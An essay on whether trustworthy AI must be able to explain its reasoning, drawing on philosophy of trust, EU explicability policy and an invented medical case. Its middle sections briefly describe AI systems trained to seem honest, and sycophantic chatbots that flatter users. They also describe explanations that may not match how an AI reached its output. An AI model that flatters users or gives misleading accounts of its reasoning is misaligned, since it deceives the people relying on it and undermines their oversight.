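# Whether trustworthy AI must be able to make its reasoning intelligible to humans

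## What the claim says

Many people who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) hold that humans can trust an AI only if it can explain what it does and why in a way they can understand. This demand has grown with machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. The derived rules can be too complex for even the system's makers to follow.

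Suppose a hospital uses such a system to advise on growths in the pancreas. The AI recommends either surgery or waiting, based on each patient's scans and records. For three years its advice has been right more often than the hospital's surgeons. Now it recommends removing one patient's whole pancreas, which would leave her dependent on insulin for life. Two surgeons who have studied the same scans would wait. When they ask the system for its reasons, it returns a probability and a list of several thousand weighted measurements, and nobody at the hospital or the company that built the system can make sense of the list.

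The case is invented, but philosophers of medicine take cases like it seriously. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) cited a 2019 review in which AI systems matched clinicians on certain diagnostic tasks. He warned that only 14 of the 31,587 articles returned by the reviewers' search compared the two on the same test data. He argued that if AI comes to surpass clinicians, they will have a duty to defer to it or align their own judgements with it.

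According to the claim, neither the patient nor her surgeons can trust this advice, however good the system's track record, meaning its observed performance regardless of how it works. "Trust" is harder to define than "intelligible", which here means understandable, in the respects that matter, to a stated human audience. Opacity is the lack of intelligibility, whether it comes from secrecy, the audience's lack of skill or, as at the hospital, complexity.

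### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, and much of their debate about what else it requires starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her example, somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, and the customers keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go. They may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, or on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also expect him to want his customers unharmed. On this account, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and someone who trusts can be let down as well as disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on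 his habits.

Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later writers turned this into the rule that only trust can end in betrayal, which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out is a stronger claim. Baier's weaker wording matters for machines because it is easier to imagine a machine letting someone down than betraying them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out critics' objections to defining trust as reliance on good will. The critics argue that people trust strangers while expecting only common decency, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. A somewhat wider definition avoids the difficulty about strangers. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, whatever its motives. Trust adds the expectation that the trusted party will act well toward the person trusting,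 whether from affection, duty or decency.

Trust is an attitude a person has, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving that trust. A system can be trustworthy even if nobody can tell, and people can trust a system that isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its target really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded. A patient who has checked her doctor's licence and references has good reason to trust him, even if he forged them all. Patients and hospitals ultimately want well-placed trust, which they give when a system is right or safe and withhold when it is not.

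### Performance trust and moral trust

Ordinary speakers make a similar distinction between competence and character. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a trust questionnaire that applies to people, robots and even animals. To build it, the researchers asked participants to place 62 words, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it will not put one at risk. They expected the words to form two clusters but found four. In a follow-up study, participants sorted 32 of the words and five irrelevant ones into bins. Between 51% and 88% of participants agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged.

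The resulting scale measures performance trust, the beliefs that an agent is reliable and capable, and moral trust, the beliefs that it is sincere and ethical. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the full 16-item version, in which "predictable" and "consistent" fall under reliable, "competent" and "meticulous" under capable, "candid" and "genuine" under sincere, and "principled" and "has integrity" under ethical.

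The hospital's three-year record provides evidence on the performance half but almost none on the moral half. An accurate system could still serve the wrong end, for example by favouring operations that earn the hospital more when the medical choice is close. Wood (2026) similarly points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without ever taking nearby civilians into account.

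A request for reasons bears on both competence and character. A surgeon may want to know whether the system has noticed something real in the scan, and the patient may want to know whether it is being honest with her. In a later version of the questionnaire, Malle and Ullman added benevolence as a fifth dimension and renamed the sincere group "transparent". Their participants had most often called that group honest, authentic or candid, so they associated openness about oneself with character rather than skill.

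The questionnaire measures how trustworthy an agent seems, so high scores would not show that the hospital's AI deserves trust. Answers on the separate dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors behind them, so the broad division is probably safer to use than the finer one. Respondents can also mark any word "Does Not Fit". They do so more often for simple robots, especially for the moral words, so some people evidently think it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is sincere.

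### Three readings of the claim

"Nobody can trust an AI that cannot make itself intelligible" can mean at least three things.

*The property reading* concerns the system itself. On this reading, an unintelligible AI cannot be trustworthy, either because intelligibility is part of deserving trust or because trustworthiness requires it.

*The evidence reading* concerns the people who must decide whether to trust an AI. On this reading, an unintelligible AI may be trustworthy, but nobody could have good enough grounds for trusting it.

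Under *the agent reading*, people may rely on an unintelligible AI as they rely on a thermometer, but they cannot trust it as they trust a doctor.

The hospital case, with a few details changed, shows how the three readings differ. Suppose the AI has picked up a real early sign of cancer and would go on advising well for every sort of patient. The property reading is then false, because the system is unintelligible but deserves trust. But nearly all the patients in its record were over sixty, and this one is thirty-four. Unless someone can follow the system's reasons, the hospital cannot tell whether the sign means the same thing at her age, so it would not be justified in trusting the system. The evidence reading in its general form is stronger, because it implies that even a large trial on younger patients would not justify that trust.

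Suppose instead that a medical adviser deserves a patient's trust only if she can weigh its reasons herself, because she will live with the result. Then no unintelligible AI could be trustworthy, however accurate, but she might still be justified in trusting one. For example, the system might print a fluent account of its reasons that has nothing to do with how it reached its advice, and a competent auditor might mistakenly certify that account. She would then have good evidence, but her trust would be misplaced, as with the forged licence. In this case, the property reading is true and the evidence reading is false.

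To isolate the agent reading, suppose large trials on patients just like her have shown that the AI is accurate. If "trustworthy" means only that the system deserves reliance, the AI is trustworthy and she is justified in relying on it, so the other two readings are false. It may still be wrong to say that she trusts it. The system might wish her neither well nor ill, and if the operation proves needless, she can blame the surgeons, the hospital or the manufacturer, but hardly the software. The agent reading could also be false while the evidence reading is true. A future AI might care about its patients, and so be a fit object of trust, while a patient who could not follow its reasons could not tell whether its care was real.

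Hatherley defends a view close to the agent reading. He contrasts a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, with a chronically ill man, who trusts the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. In his view, people can rely on AI as the burglar relies on the homeowner, but they can never trust it, because it has no motives toward anyone and cannot bear the obligations that trust creates. He quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were built to serve his interests. The philosopher Mark Ryan reached the same conclusion about systems built for limited tasks. *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Ryan's paper, suggests softening Ryan's "no" to "not yet", since later systems might acquire what present ones lack.

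If these arguments are right that AI cannot be trusted because it has no motives, then even a fully intelligible AI cannot be trusted. The agent reading supports a demand for intelligibility only with a further premise, such as that answering for one's reasons is part of what makes someone worthy of trust. Philosophers have long disputed whether any of the readings is true.

### A capacity, and whose capacity it is

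The claim is that a trustworthy AI "must be able to" make its reasoning intelligible, which does not require it to explain every decision. A good surgeon does not justify each incision, but she could explain any of them if asked by a patient or at an inquest. The hospital's AI falls short because it cannot give the surgeons a usable answer when they ask, and it would fall short even if they had never asked.

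Besides being convenient, the weaker demand leaves more room for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, beyond some point, the more closely one person monitors another, the less she trusts him. Requiring the AI to justify every recommendation before anyone acts on it would come close to replacing trust with supervision. If the AI only has to be able to explain its recommendations when asked, the surgeons can act on most of them and question the ones that worry them.

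The wording also leaves open who does the explaining. An AI might explain itself, for example by writing that it advises surgery because a duct has widened since the last scan. Or researchers might explain it through interpretability, which accounts for a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Taken literally, the claim requires an AI to explain itself, but many of its supporters would presumably accept a system that couldn't do so if researchers could interpret it.

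The choice affects what else people must trust. When an AI explains itself, the explanation is another output of the system under suspicion, so the listener needs some assurance that the system is candid, which is a matter of moral trust. Interpretability depends on the researchers' skill and honesty rather than the system's candour, but the patient can seldom judge those either.

### How the demand entered policy

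Policy documents usually call this demand "explicability". *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of AI principles from bodies that included a House of Lords committee and the engineers' association IEEE. Most of the 47 principles fitted the four long familiar in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Every set also included, in some form, a requirement that people understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, though the wording ranged from "transparency" to "intelligibility". This requirement did not fit the four, so *AI4People* made it a fifth principle with two parts: intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

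They argued that the other four principles depend on the fifth, because people cannot tell whether an AI does good or harm without understanding what it is doing, and cannot sensibly decide what to delegate to it without knowing how it would act in their place. They recommended that individuals be able to obtain a clear, factual explanation, "especially in the event of unwanted consequences". For cases in which disclosure would be too dangerous, they suggested a route to trust that doesn't rely on understanding the system. Its trustworthiness could be judged by zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

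The principle reached European policy within months. An independent expert group set up by the European Commission published draft guidelines in December 2018 and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The passage on explicability, reproduced in the online ethics guide *Explicability*, describes it as "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust", but decisions need only be explainable "to the extent possible". For "black box" systems, whose particular outputs nobody can explain, the passage offers substitutes such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. The pancreas system might meet those terms with good records and an outside audit, even if nobody ever followed its reasons. This is nearer to a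 mild form of the evidence reading, in which people need grounds for trust and an explanation is the usual kind but not the only one. The guidelines do not adopt the property reading. They also give a reason that has little to do with trust, which is that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it.

It is less clear what the experts meant by "trust". Wood complains that they took a definition from the literature and did nothing further with it. That definition combines beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability with a willingness to depend on another in a risky situation. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss researchers had already objected to the draft's whole framing, under the title *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

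Pets' trust in their owners looks like a counterexample to the claim. A dog lets its owner hold it still for an injection whose purpose it can't understand, and most people would say its trust is well placed.

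## Philosophical arguments for and against

*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) argues from the nature of trust that trustworthy AI must be able to make its reasoning intelligible to humans. Some opponents reply that good results are enough, and others that human minds are just as opaque as machines.

### From trust to transparency

Von Eschenbach's argument concerns deep learning, a kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple computing units. It has five steps:

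1. A trusts B with a task only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent and would act on A's behalf.
2. To act on A's behalf, B must do the task in a way that fits A's interests and values, or at least does not go against them.
3. A can have good reason to expect this only with some insight into how and why B acts.
4. Deep-learning systems are opaque, so they give A no such insight.
5. Therefore A cannot appropriately trust a deep-learning system, however reliable it is.

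He supports the second step with the example of a broker. An investor who cares about climate change gives her savings to a broker who knows her views, and he puts the money into fossil fuels. She earns a good return but still has reason to feel betrayed. The pancreas patient might feel the same if the hospital's system had aimed only at survival, when she cared a great deal about living without insulin.

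His example for the fourth step is Deep Patient, a network that researchers trained on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted later illnesses, including diabetes and schizophrenia, better than simpler algorithms did. But the researchers didn't know how it reached its predictions, so they couldn't learn from it or tell a patient what was making her ill.

The third step concerns what A has reason to believe, so this is a defence of the evidence reading. Von Eschenbach also asks for less than the word "transparency" suggests. He points out that a complete account of a doctor's brain would not make her patients trust her more. They want to know why she recommends this treatment and whether she has their interests in mind, which they can learn without studying the biology of the disease.

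A patient does not have to understand the AI herself. She can trust her physician, who trusts a technician, who can presumably follow the software's explanations. Von Eschenbach calls this arrangement of people and machines a socio-technical system and thinks it is the proper object of trust. He allows that people can be justified in accepting a black box's output on the word of experts and organisations they have reason to trust.

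That concession makes the third step harder to defend. Nobody at the hospital can make sense of the system's reasons, so the patient cannot rely on someone else's understanding of them. If the experts there may vouch for the system because it has tested well, then trust does not require insight into how and why it works. If good test results are not enough for them to vouch for it, the patient still has no grounds for trusting it.

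The third step also looks doubtful in the broker's case. His client can find out about the fossil fuels from her account statement, which lists what he bought, without knowing his reasoning. Software's outputs can be just as revealing. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US courts and probation offices use to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. This evidence about whom the system serves came from comparing its predictions with what the defendants later did. However, later analysts disputed ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias, and von Eschenbach notes that they found other serious concerns that the tool's secrecy had hidden. Outputs can therefore suggest that something is wrong without establishing what it is.

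### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2025) argues that explainability is unnecessary for any trust in AI "that matters". He accepts that it is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that those kinds are inappropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds don't require it.

Baron said in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), that only strong, interpersonal kinds of trust need explanations. Someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat may expect him to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. That expectation is reasonable only if she understands why he acts as he does. Trusting an AI in this way would require the same understanding, but Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust present systems like this because they have no minds and therefore no goodwill.

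That leaves what he calls moderate trust. He discusses two forms of it. In one, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has defended, a person relies on something and stops asking whether she should. In the other, she hands over a decision that would normally be hers, much as people give a lawyer power of attorney. She expects the AI to work and also thinks it *ought* to work as its makers said it would. If it fails, any moral blame falls on the makers.

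Baron argues that moderate trust needs no explanation, and he starts with reliance. Testers can measure how often a diagnostic system is right, and whether it stays right for patients in other countries, without looking inside it. He imagines someone who finds an alien device that recommends recipes, tries it for a long time, and keeps liking the results. Nobody on Earth could explain the device, even in principle, but it seems reasonable for her to rely on it. Moderate trust adds only that she stops questioning the device, and a long run of good recipes seems to justify that too.

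Ning Fan replied the same year in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Ian Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that people cannot appropriately trust these systems because they are opaque. Robertson sides with Baron. He takes Baron to hold that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system "given a sound inductive basis", that is, if what it has done so far is a sound basis for inferring what it will do. Robertson argues that the case for this view is stronger than Fan allows.

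Fan's title goes further than von Eschenbach did by making explainability a condition of deserving trust, which is the property reading. That reading is hard to defend in general. Suppose two systems would give the same advice in every possible case, but people can understand only one of them. Either both deserve reliance or neither does. Calling only the intelligible one trustworthy assumes that trustworthiness involves more than performance, such as being able to answer for one's advice. That may well be right for some roles, but it needs its own argument.

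The disagreement is easier to assess as one about evidence, in which case it depends on von Eschenbach's third step. Baron and Robertson think a record of good results can replace insight, provided the induction is sound. The alien device example makes this look easier than it often is. A bad recipe does little harm, the cook discovers the mistake at dinner, and conditions change little from one dinner to the next. The pancreas patient, however, is much younger than most people in the system's record, and if she has the operation, she may never learn how she would have fared without it. Large trials on patients her age might make the induction sound without any explanation. So Baron seems right that explanations are not necessary in every case, but until somebody runs those trials, his argument gives the hospital little reason to rely on the system.

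If trust has to be more than reliance, Baron's moderate trust may not qualify. Ryan accepted that AI meets the conditions of the rational account of trust, but replied that this account describes a form of reliance. Agreeing with this would weaken Baron's position little, since he also thinks that present AI is unfit for anything stronger.

However, his conclusion may not apply to future systems. He rules out strong trust because the systems in general use today lack the necessary mental states. If future systems had something like goodwill, strong trust in them might become appropriate, and his premises would then imply that people need to understand why those systems act as they do.

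Baron also sees reasons unrelated to trust for wanting explanations. If an AI tells Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, that a woman owes it a large debt, she needs an explanation she can use to challenge the decision. He also suggests that a society that refused to depend on inscrutable systems might be morally healthier, though it would give up some efficiency.

### Are people any easier to read?

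John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they demand a full account of how an algorithm reached its decision. Much human judgement relies on hunches, and people are often wrong about why they decided as they did. Peters (2022) reports in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that Zerilli has proposed a more even-handed test. An AI's explanations should let people predict its outputs clearly better than chance, and at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict what they will decide.

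The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued from psychological findings that an unbiased assessor would give humans and deep networks similar scores for transparency. In one such experiment, by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

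*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* describes a legal version of this argument, the "universal inscrutability argument", which holds that brains are as inaccessible as AI systems, so a legal decision made with AI should carry no duty of explanation beyond those the law already imposes. Critics of the argument reply that people who ask a judge for reasons want a justification and want to know what motivated the decision, not how her brain works.

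Peters makes two objections of his own. First, evidence that people are *frequently* mistaken about their reasons doesn't show that human decisions are never more transparent than algorithmic ones. Second, drawing on research into what philosophers call mindshaping, he argues that people who give a reason for a decision often commit themselves to that reason as well as describing it. A manager who tells a rejected applicant that she based her choice on experience has some motive to go by experience next time, even if she actually followed a hunch. Her explanation may therefore be inaccurate when she gives it but still be a good guide to her later decisions.

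People who give reasons usually commit themselves to acting consistently with them, but the explanation software that Peters had in mind creates no such commitment. One widely used method, LIME, varies the inputs to an opaque model, records how the outputs change, and fits a much simpler model to the pattern around a particular case. For a patient with suspected flu, it might return "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". LIME infers these reasons from the opaque model's behaviour, and nothing requires that model's later outputs to be consistent with them. People who hear the explanation may assume that it carries the same commitment as human reasons, and so trust the system more than they should.

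Language models complicate this objection. A model's next words depend partly on what it has already written, so a reason it states can influence what follows within a conversation. Only experiments could show whether that reason governs the model's behaviour as a promise governs a person's.

Seeming honest is also weaker evidence of honesty in an AI system than in a person. Many people get nervous and struggle to act normally when they lie, and humans may have evolved both to give such signs and to notice them. A person's apparent honesty is therefore some evidence that she is honest. Companies train AI systems on human writing and then on human approval, which rewards the systems for seeming honest whether or not they are. The familiar result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or leaves out what they would rather not hear.

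Passing a test can be weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a person. A person who passes the bar exam has probably learned much else that a lawyer needs to know, because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar combinations, but an AI that passes may lack some of those other abilities. Image classifiers, for example, can seem to have mastered a category and then mislabel a picture after changes too small for a human to see.

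These differences are a good reason not to apply the ordinary standards for trusting people to AI, but they do not show that an AI must explain itself. A training process that rewards models for seeming honest will also reward explanations that sound honest, so the argument counts against relying on an AI's explanations of itself at least as much as against relying on its trustworthy manner. It gives more support to methods that don't depend on what the system says about itself, such as interpretability and testing. Engineers can examine every number inside a model and run the same case thousands of times with small changes, which nobody can do with a person.

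Von Eschenbach answers the double-standard charge by arguing that most people's trust in AI depends on experts, who give their reasons in the same everyday terms they would use about anything else. This removes the unfairness for the patient only by shifting the difficulty to the experts.

### Who can answer for an opaque tool in science?

Modern scientists depend on colleagues whose work nobody else on the team can fully assess. They also use AI to sort more data than they could check by hand. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) starts from the widely accepted view that depending on colleagues in this way requires trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. AI applications can't be held accountable. Ordinary instruments can't either, but a scientist can answer for them. Koskinen argues that nobody can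 answer for how an opaque application works, so scientists who rely on one do so blindly.

This version of the agent reading does support a demand for intelligibility. Koskinen wants a human to take responsibility for the AI, rather than the AI to be trustworthy in its own right, and she thinks no one can take that responsibility if the tool is opaque.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disagreed with Koskinen. Koskinen replied that somebody must be able, on request, to describe the basis of a classification and explain the criteria behind individual cases, because otherwise no one can guarantee that the choices made along the way were acceptable. In a second response, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) objected that if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust a human scientist, since scientists cannot give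 that guarantee either when irrelevant features can influence them without their knowing.

Peters illustrates this with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports her diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques, protein deposits associated with the disease, in a particular region. She adds that she trained on thousands of such scans and has been highly accurate. Her colleagues would normally accept this, and Peters argues that an opaque model can in principle offer something similar. Software can highlight the parts of the scan that most influenced the diagnosis, and the developers can report the model's training and accuracy. They can also check the highlighting, for example by masking those parts to see whether the model's performance drops.

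The comparison is weaker than it first appears. The radiologist's training and accuracy are a track record. Only the plaques explain her conclusion, and they do so because her colleagues already know what plaques mean. Von Eschenbach makes the same point about heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affected a classifier's output. They help explain the output only when people recognise what the marked regions show. If the pancreas system highlighted a texture that no radiologist had ever noticed, the surgeons would know which region affected its output but not why.

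Peters defended human transparency in 2022 and stressed human opacity in 2024. These positions are compatible because he holds that people are sometimes easier to understand than machines and that neither has to be fully understandable. He sets demanding conditions for trusting developers. Their models must be accurate, validated by relevant experts, designed with scientists' help, and continually monitored. The models' explanations must also be understandable and "sufficiently faithful", meaning close enough to what produced the output. He admits that current methods may need much improvement. So Peters defends a mild evidence reading, on which scientists need some explanation but can tolerate gaps in it, and he suggests that trust should vary in degree accordingly.

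The two also disagree about responsibility. Peters worries that Koskinen's view would let developers escape blame by pleading that their systems are opaque. Koskinen replies that developers can be morally and even legally responsible for releasing tools whose workings they cannot vouch for. Peters answers that developers choose the training data, run the tests and retrain the model when it relies on the wrong features, so they can also be held responsible for the knowledge it produces. Koskinen's argument seems stronger here. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty brake without being able to explain why it failed, and her point is that science needs someone who can explain why. Peters is more convincing in arguing against full transparency, a standard no scientist could meet.

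### Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI can deserve trust without goodwill and without a human to vouch for it. In their account, first given in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that they distinguish two kinds of function. A design function is what the makers intended the thing to do, while an etiological function arises from a history of doing something successfully. A knife has the function of cutting both because its makers meant it to cut and because people kept making knives that cut well. On this view, an AI with a strong disposition to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as it can be. Goodwill would add to its trustworthiness but isn't required.

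In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer four critics of the account and attack its rivals, including the view that people can trust only what can betray them. Drivers say they trust their own nearly new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck that hasn't passed a safety test in years. Kelp and Simion object that the betrayal theory makes all these drivers mistaken about their own attitudes. The objection has some force, but people often use "trust" loosely to mean reliance. A driver who says her car let her down rarely thinks it wronged her.

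The account gives sensible results for cancer-detection systems but may count too many other AIs as untrustworthy. Novel systems present a different problem, because they have no history of success to give them an etiological function. Their obligations would then depend on their makers' intentions, which can be bad. For example, a system might reliably steer patients toward profitable operations, as its designers wanted, but few patients would call it trustworthy.

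On Simion and Kelp's view, intelligibility can be a condition of trustworthiness for some AI systems and not for others. If a company builds a system to advise surgeons and justify its advice, part of the system's function is to give reasons the surgeons can use. If it can't, it falls short of its obligations, however accurate it is. A program that counts cells on a slide would have no such obligation.

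### Which decisions need explaining?

Scott Robbins also argues that the need for explanation depends on what the AI is used for, but he draws a more restrictive conclusion. He thinks the principle of explicability is misdirected because it applies to the system making the decision, while people need an explanation of the decision itself. As von Eschenbach summarises the argument, explanations matter only when something moral is at stake, and their purpose is to keep humans in control. Low-stakes decisions need no explanation, whether a human or an AI makes them. Robbins concludes that AI should not make any decision that does need an explanation.

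The hospital would then have to stop using a system that had been right more often than its surgeons. Von Eschenbach accepts most of Robbins's premises but rejects this conclusion, because the AI seldom decides alone. The surgeons can consider its recommendation and still give the patient reasons of their own. This reply is convincing when they have such reasons, but it fails in the hard case, where all their reasons favor waiting and only the AI recommends the operation.

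Robbins is right that explaining a system and justifying its decisions are different things. A hospital could explain exactly how its software ranks patients for a transplant without showing that the ranking is fair. To show that, it would need moral reasons, which no account of how the software works can supply. The view that nobody ever needs explanations also has problems. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviewed four papers arguing that neither trust nor other goals require explanations, and found that there was still room to think responsible AI requires them. Surgeons who cannot see why an accurate system's recommendation differs from their own judgment may overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Engineers who don't know what caused a mistake may not know what to repair.

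Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a middle course by treating explicability as a prima facie duty, which is binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. In Cheon's view, explicability gives people affected by a decision good grounds for trusting it and gives decision-makers more control over their own choices. A hospital, for example, would owe its patients an explanation where it could provide one, but saving a life might sometimes matter more.

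### Explanations and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, give explanations a more modest role. They draw on an account in which trusting something means relying on it without monitoring it. Explanations contribute to trust when they help justify the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to stop monitoring it. A surgeon might at first check every recommendation against the scans. After reading the system's reasons for a few hundred recommendations and finding those reasons sound, she might check only the unusual cases.

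This fits the mild form of the evidence reading, since a long trial might also justify less monitoring. But a fluent, false account of the system's reasons could persuade the surgeon to stop checking without justifying that decision, leaving her worse off than if she had received no explanation. Even a justified belief can go out of date. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* treats trustworthiness as relative to a time, which suits software that its makers keep changing. A surgeon who stopped monitoring last year may have good reason to start again after an update.

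### What the arguments settle

Not every trustworthy AI must be able to make its reasoning intelligible to humans. At most, this is required of systems whose job includes giving reasons, or in roles where an adviser owes the person being advised an answer. That may include much of medicine and law, so the exception is large.

If "trustworthy AI" means AI that is itself a trustworthy agent, the arguments imply that present AI does not qualify because it lacks goodwill, unless Simion and Kelp are right that trustworthiness does not require goodwill. Explanations of the system's reasoning would not give it goodwill, but they could allow a human to take responsibility for it. Peters's criticism does not refute this part of Koskinen's argument.

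The evidence reading remains the least settled philosophically. Nobody has shown that understanding is the only possible ground for trust, and Baron's alien device is a fair counterexample to that claim. But his argument depends on the induction being sound, and how often it is sound for real systems, in cases unlike those already tested, is an empirical question. The value of requiring explanations instead is also an empirical question. Explanations are worth demanding only if they match what produced the output and make people better at telling when the system is wrong. Even a faithful explanation would not help the surgeons if they could not learn to recognise the sign the AI had found in the scan.

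## What trust between people and animals shows

If the surgeons could never learn to recognise what the pancreas AI had found, their relationship to it would be much like a dog's relationship to its owner at the vet's. Dogs often do well in that position, which is why pets look like a counterexample to the claim that a trustworthy AI must be able to make its reasoning intelligible.

### A dog goes in for surgery

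Imagine a dog with a growth on her spleen that could burst and kill her. Her owner gives her no breakfast, drives her to a clinic she hates, and holds her while a stranger shaves her leg and puts a needle in it. She wakes up sore, with a plastic cone round her neck. None of this can make sense to her, and parts of it must feel like an attack, but she puts up with it because her owner is there. He has paid for scans and talked to the vet, and he chose surgery because he wants her to live.

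The argument from this case has five steps:

1. The dog trusts her owner.
2. Her trust is well placed, because he means well and surgery is the right choice.
3. She cannot understand any of his reasons.
4. So trust can be well placed even if the one who trusts cannot understand the one she trusts.
5. If this is true of dogs and owners, it can be true of people and AI. A trustworthy AI therefore need not be able to make its reasoning intelligible to humans.

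In a talk on religious faith, The Sewanee Review's *A paper read to the Socratic Club, Oxford*, the writer C. S. Lewis used the examples of a dog being freed from a trap and a small child having a splinter removed. (Bible Gateway's *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2024) reprints the passage under his name.) To free the dog, a rescuer may have to push its paw further into the trap. The dog has to go against its own senses, perhaps with nothing to rely on but the rescuer's smell. Lewis pointed out that nobody afterwards thinks the dog or the child stupid for trusting. Trust involves expecting another party to act well toward oneself, and the child example makes the same point for a sceptic who doubts that a dog expects anything so definite.

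He concluded that if a good God understands people's needs far better than they do, they should expect some of his actions to look neither kind nor wise, and should trust him anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a benevolent AI far more intelligent than people. But it depends on the stronger party being good, and the dog's trust is no evidence that it is.

### Good owners and bad ones

Lewis saw that such trust can be misplaced. The dog may lick the face of a man who frees it from the trap only to vivisect it later. Lewis also retold a story about a theatre fire in which a bearded man leapt onto the stage and ordered the panicking audience back to their seats. He spoke with such authority that they obeyed, and they burned to death while he walked out and took a cab.

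Dogs can stay attached to owners who neglect or hurt them. If the owner in the surgery case had grown tired of his dog and brought her in to be put down, she might have walked through the door just as willingly, so her trust is not evidence of what he intends. Dogs learn from how people treat them, and one that has been kicked may flinch from a raised foot. But years of being fed and walked don't enable a dog to distinguish a life-saving operation from a lethal injection.

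The second step of the argument therefore claims too much. Well-placed trust would stop if the trusted person stopped being trustworthy. This dog trusts a man who deserves it, but by luck rather than judgment. Her case does refute one version of the property reading, on which a person deserves trust only if whoever trusts him can understand him. It does not refute the evidence reading, because she has no good grounds for believing that this operation will help her.

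### The people who understand the owner

Other people also make the dog safer than her own judgement could. The vet can look at the scans, ask the owner why he wants the operation, and refuse to perform it. Neighbours can report a starving dog, and in many countries a court can take one away under welfare laws. These protections work because other humans can understand the owner's conduct and recognise cruelty in it. In the surgery case, plenty of people can understand the owner even though his dog can't.

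An AI that no human could understand would be like an owner who lived alone with his dog on an island. He might treat her very well, but nobody would step in if he didn't. *Making Dogs Smarter Than Humans*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares trust in an incomprehensible superintelligence to the belief that God works in mysterious ways. It warns that even a vastly improved human brain would be risky to trust, since no human is entirely good.

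People also have more choice than the dog, who did not choose her owner and can only trust him or resist. Societies can still decide whether to deploy an AI, and the possibility that it will turn out to be kind is a poor reason to give up that choice. Individuals have less choice than societies do, as with the pancreas patient, who had no say in which software her hospital bought.

A dog loses nothing when its owner doesn't explain its surgery, because it couldn't use the explanation. A person can understand many reasons, though not all, and use them to object, ask for something else or prepare for what is coming. When an adviser could have explained but didn't, the person loses the chance to use those reasons.

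Another question is whose idea of a good life counts, since owners routinely act on their own view of what is good for an animal. In *the place of humans in machine society*, the writer Trevor Klee describes his dog Jasper, whom people picked up from a ditch in Mississippi, vaccinated, neutered and eventually moved to Boston. Jasper can't turn the doorknobs in his home or understand the rules of the roads nearby. Klee thinks Jasper has quite a good life, but he fears that by 2095 his own children may live in the same way, looked after by more capable creatures in a world where they aren't needed. He would not want to live in that world himself.

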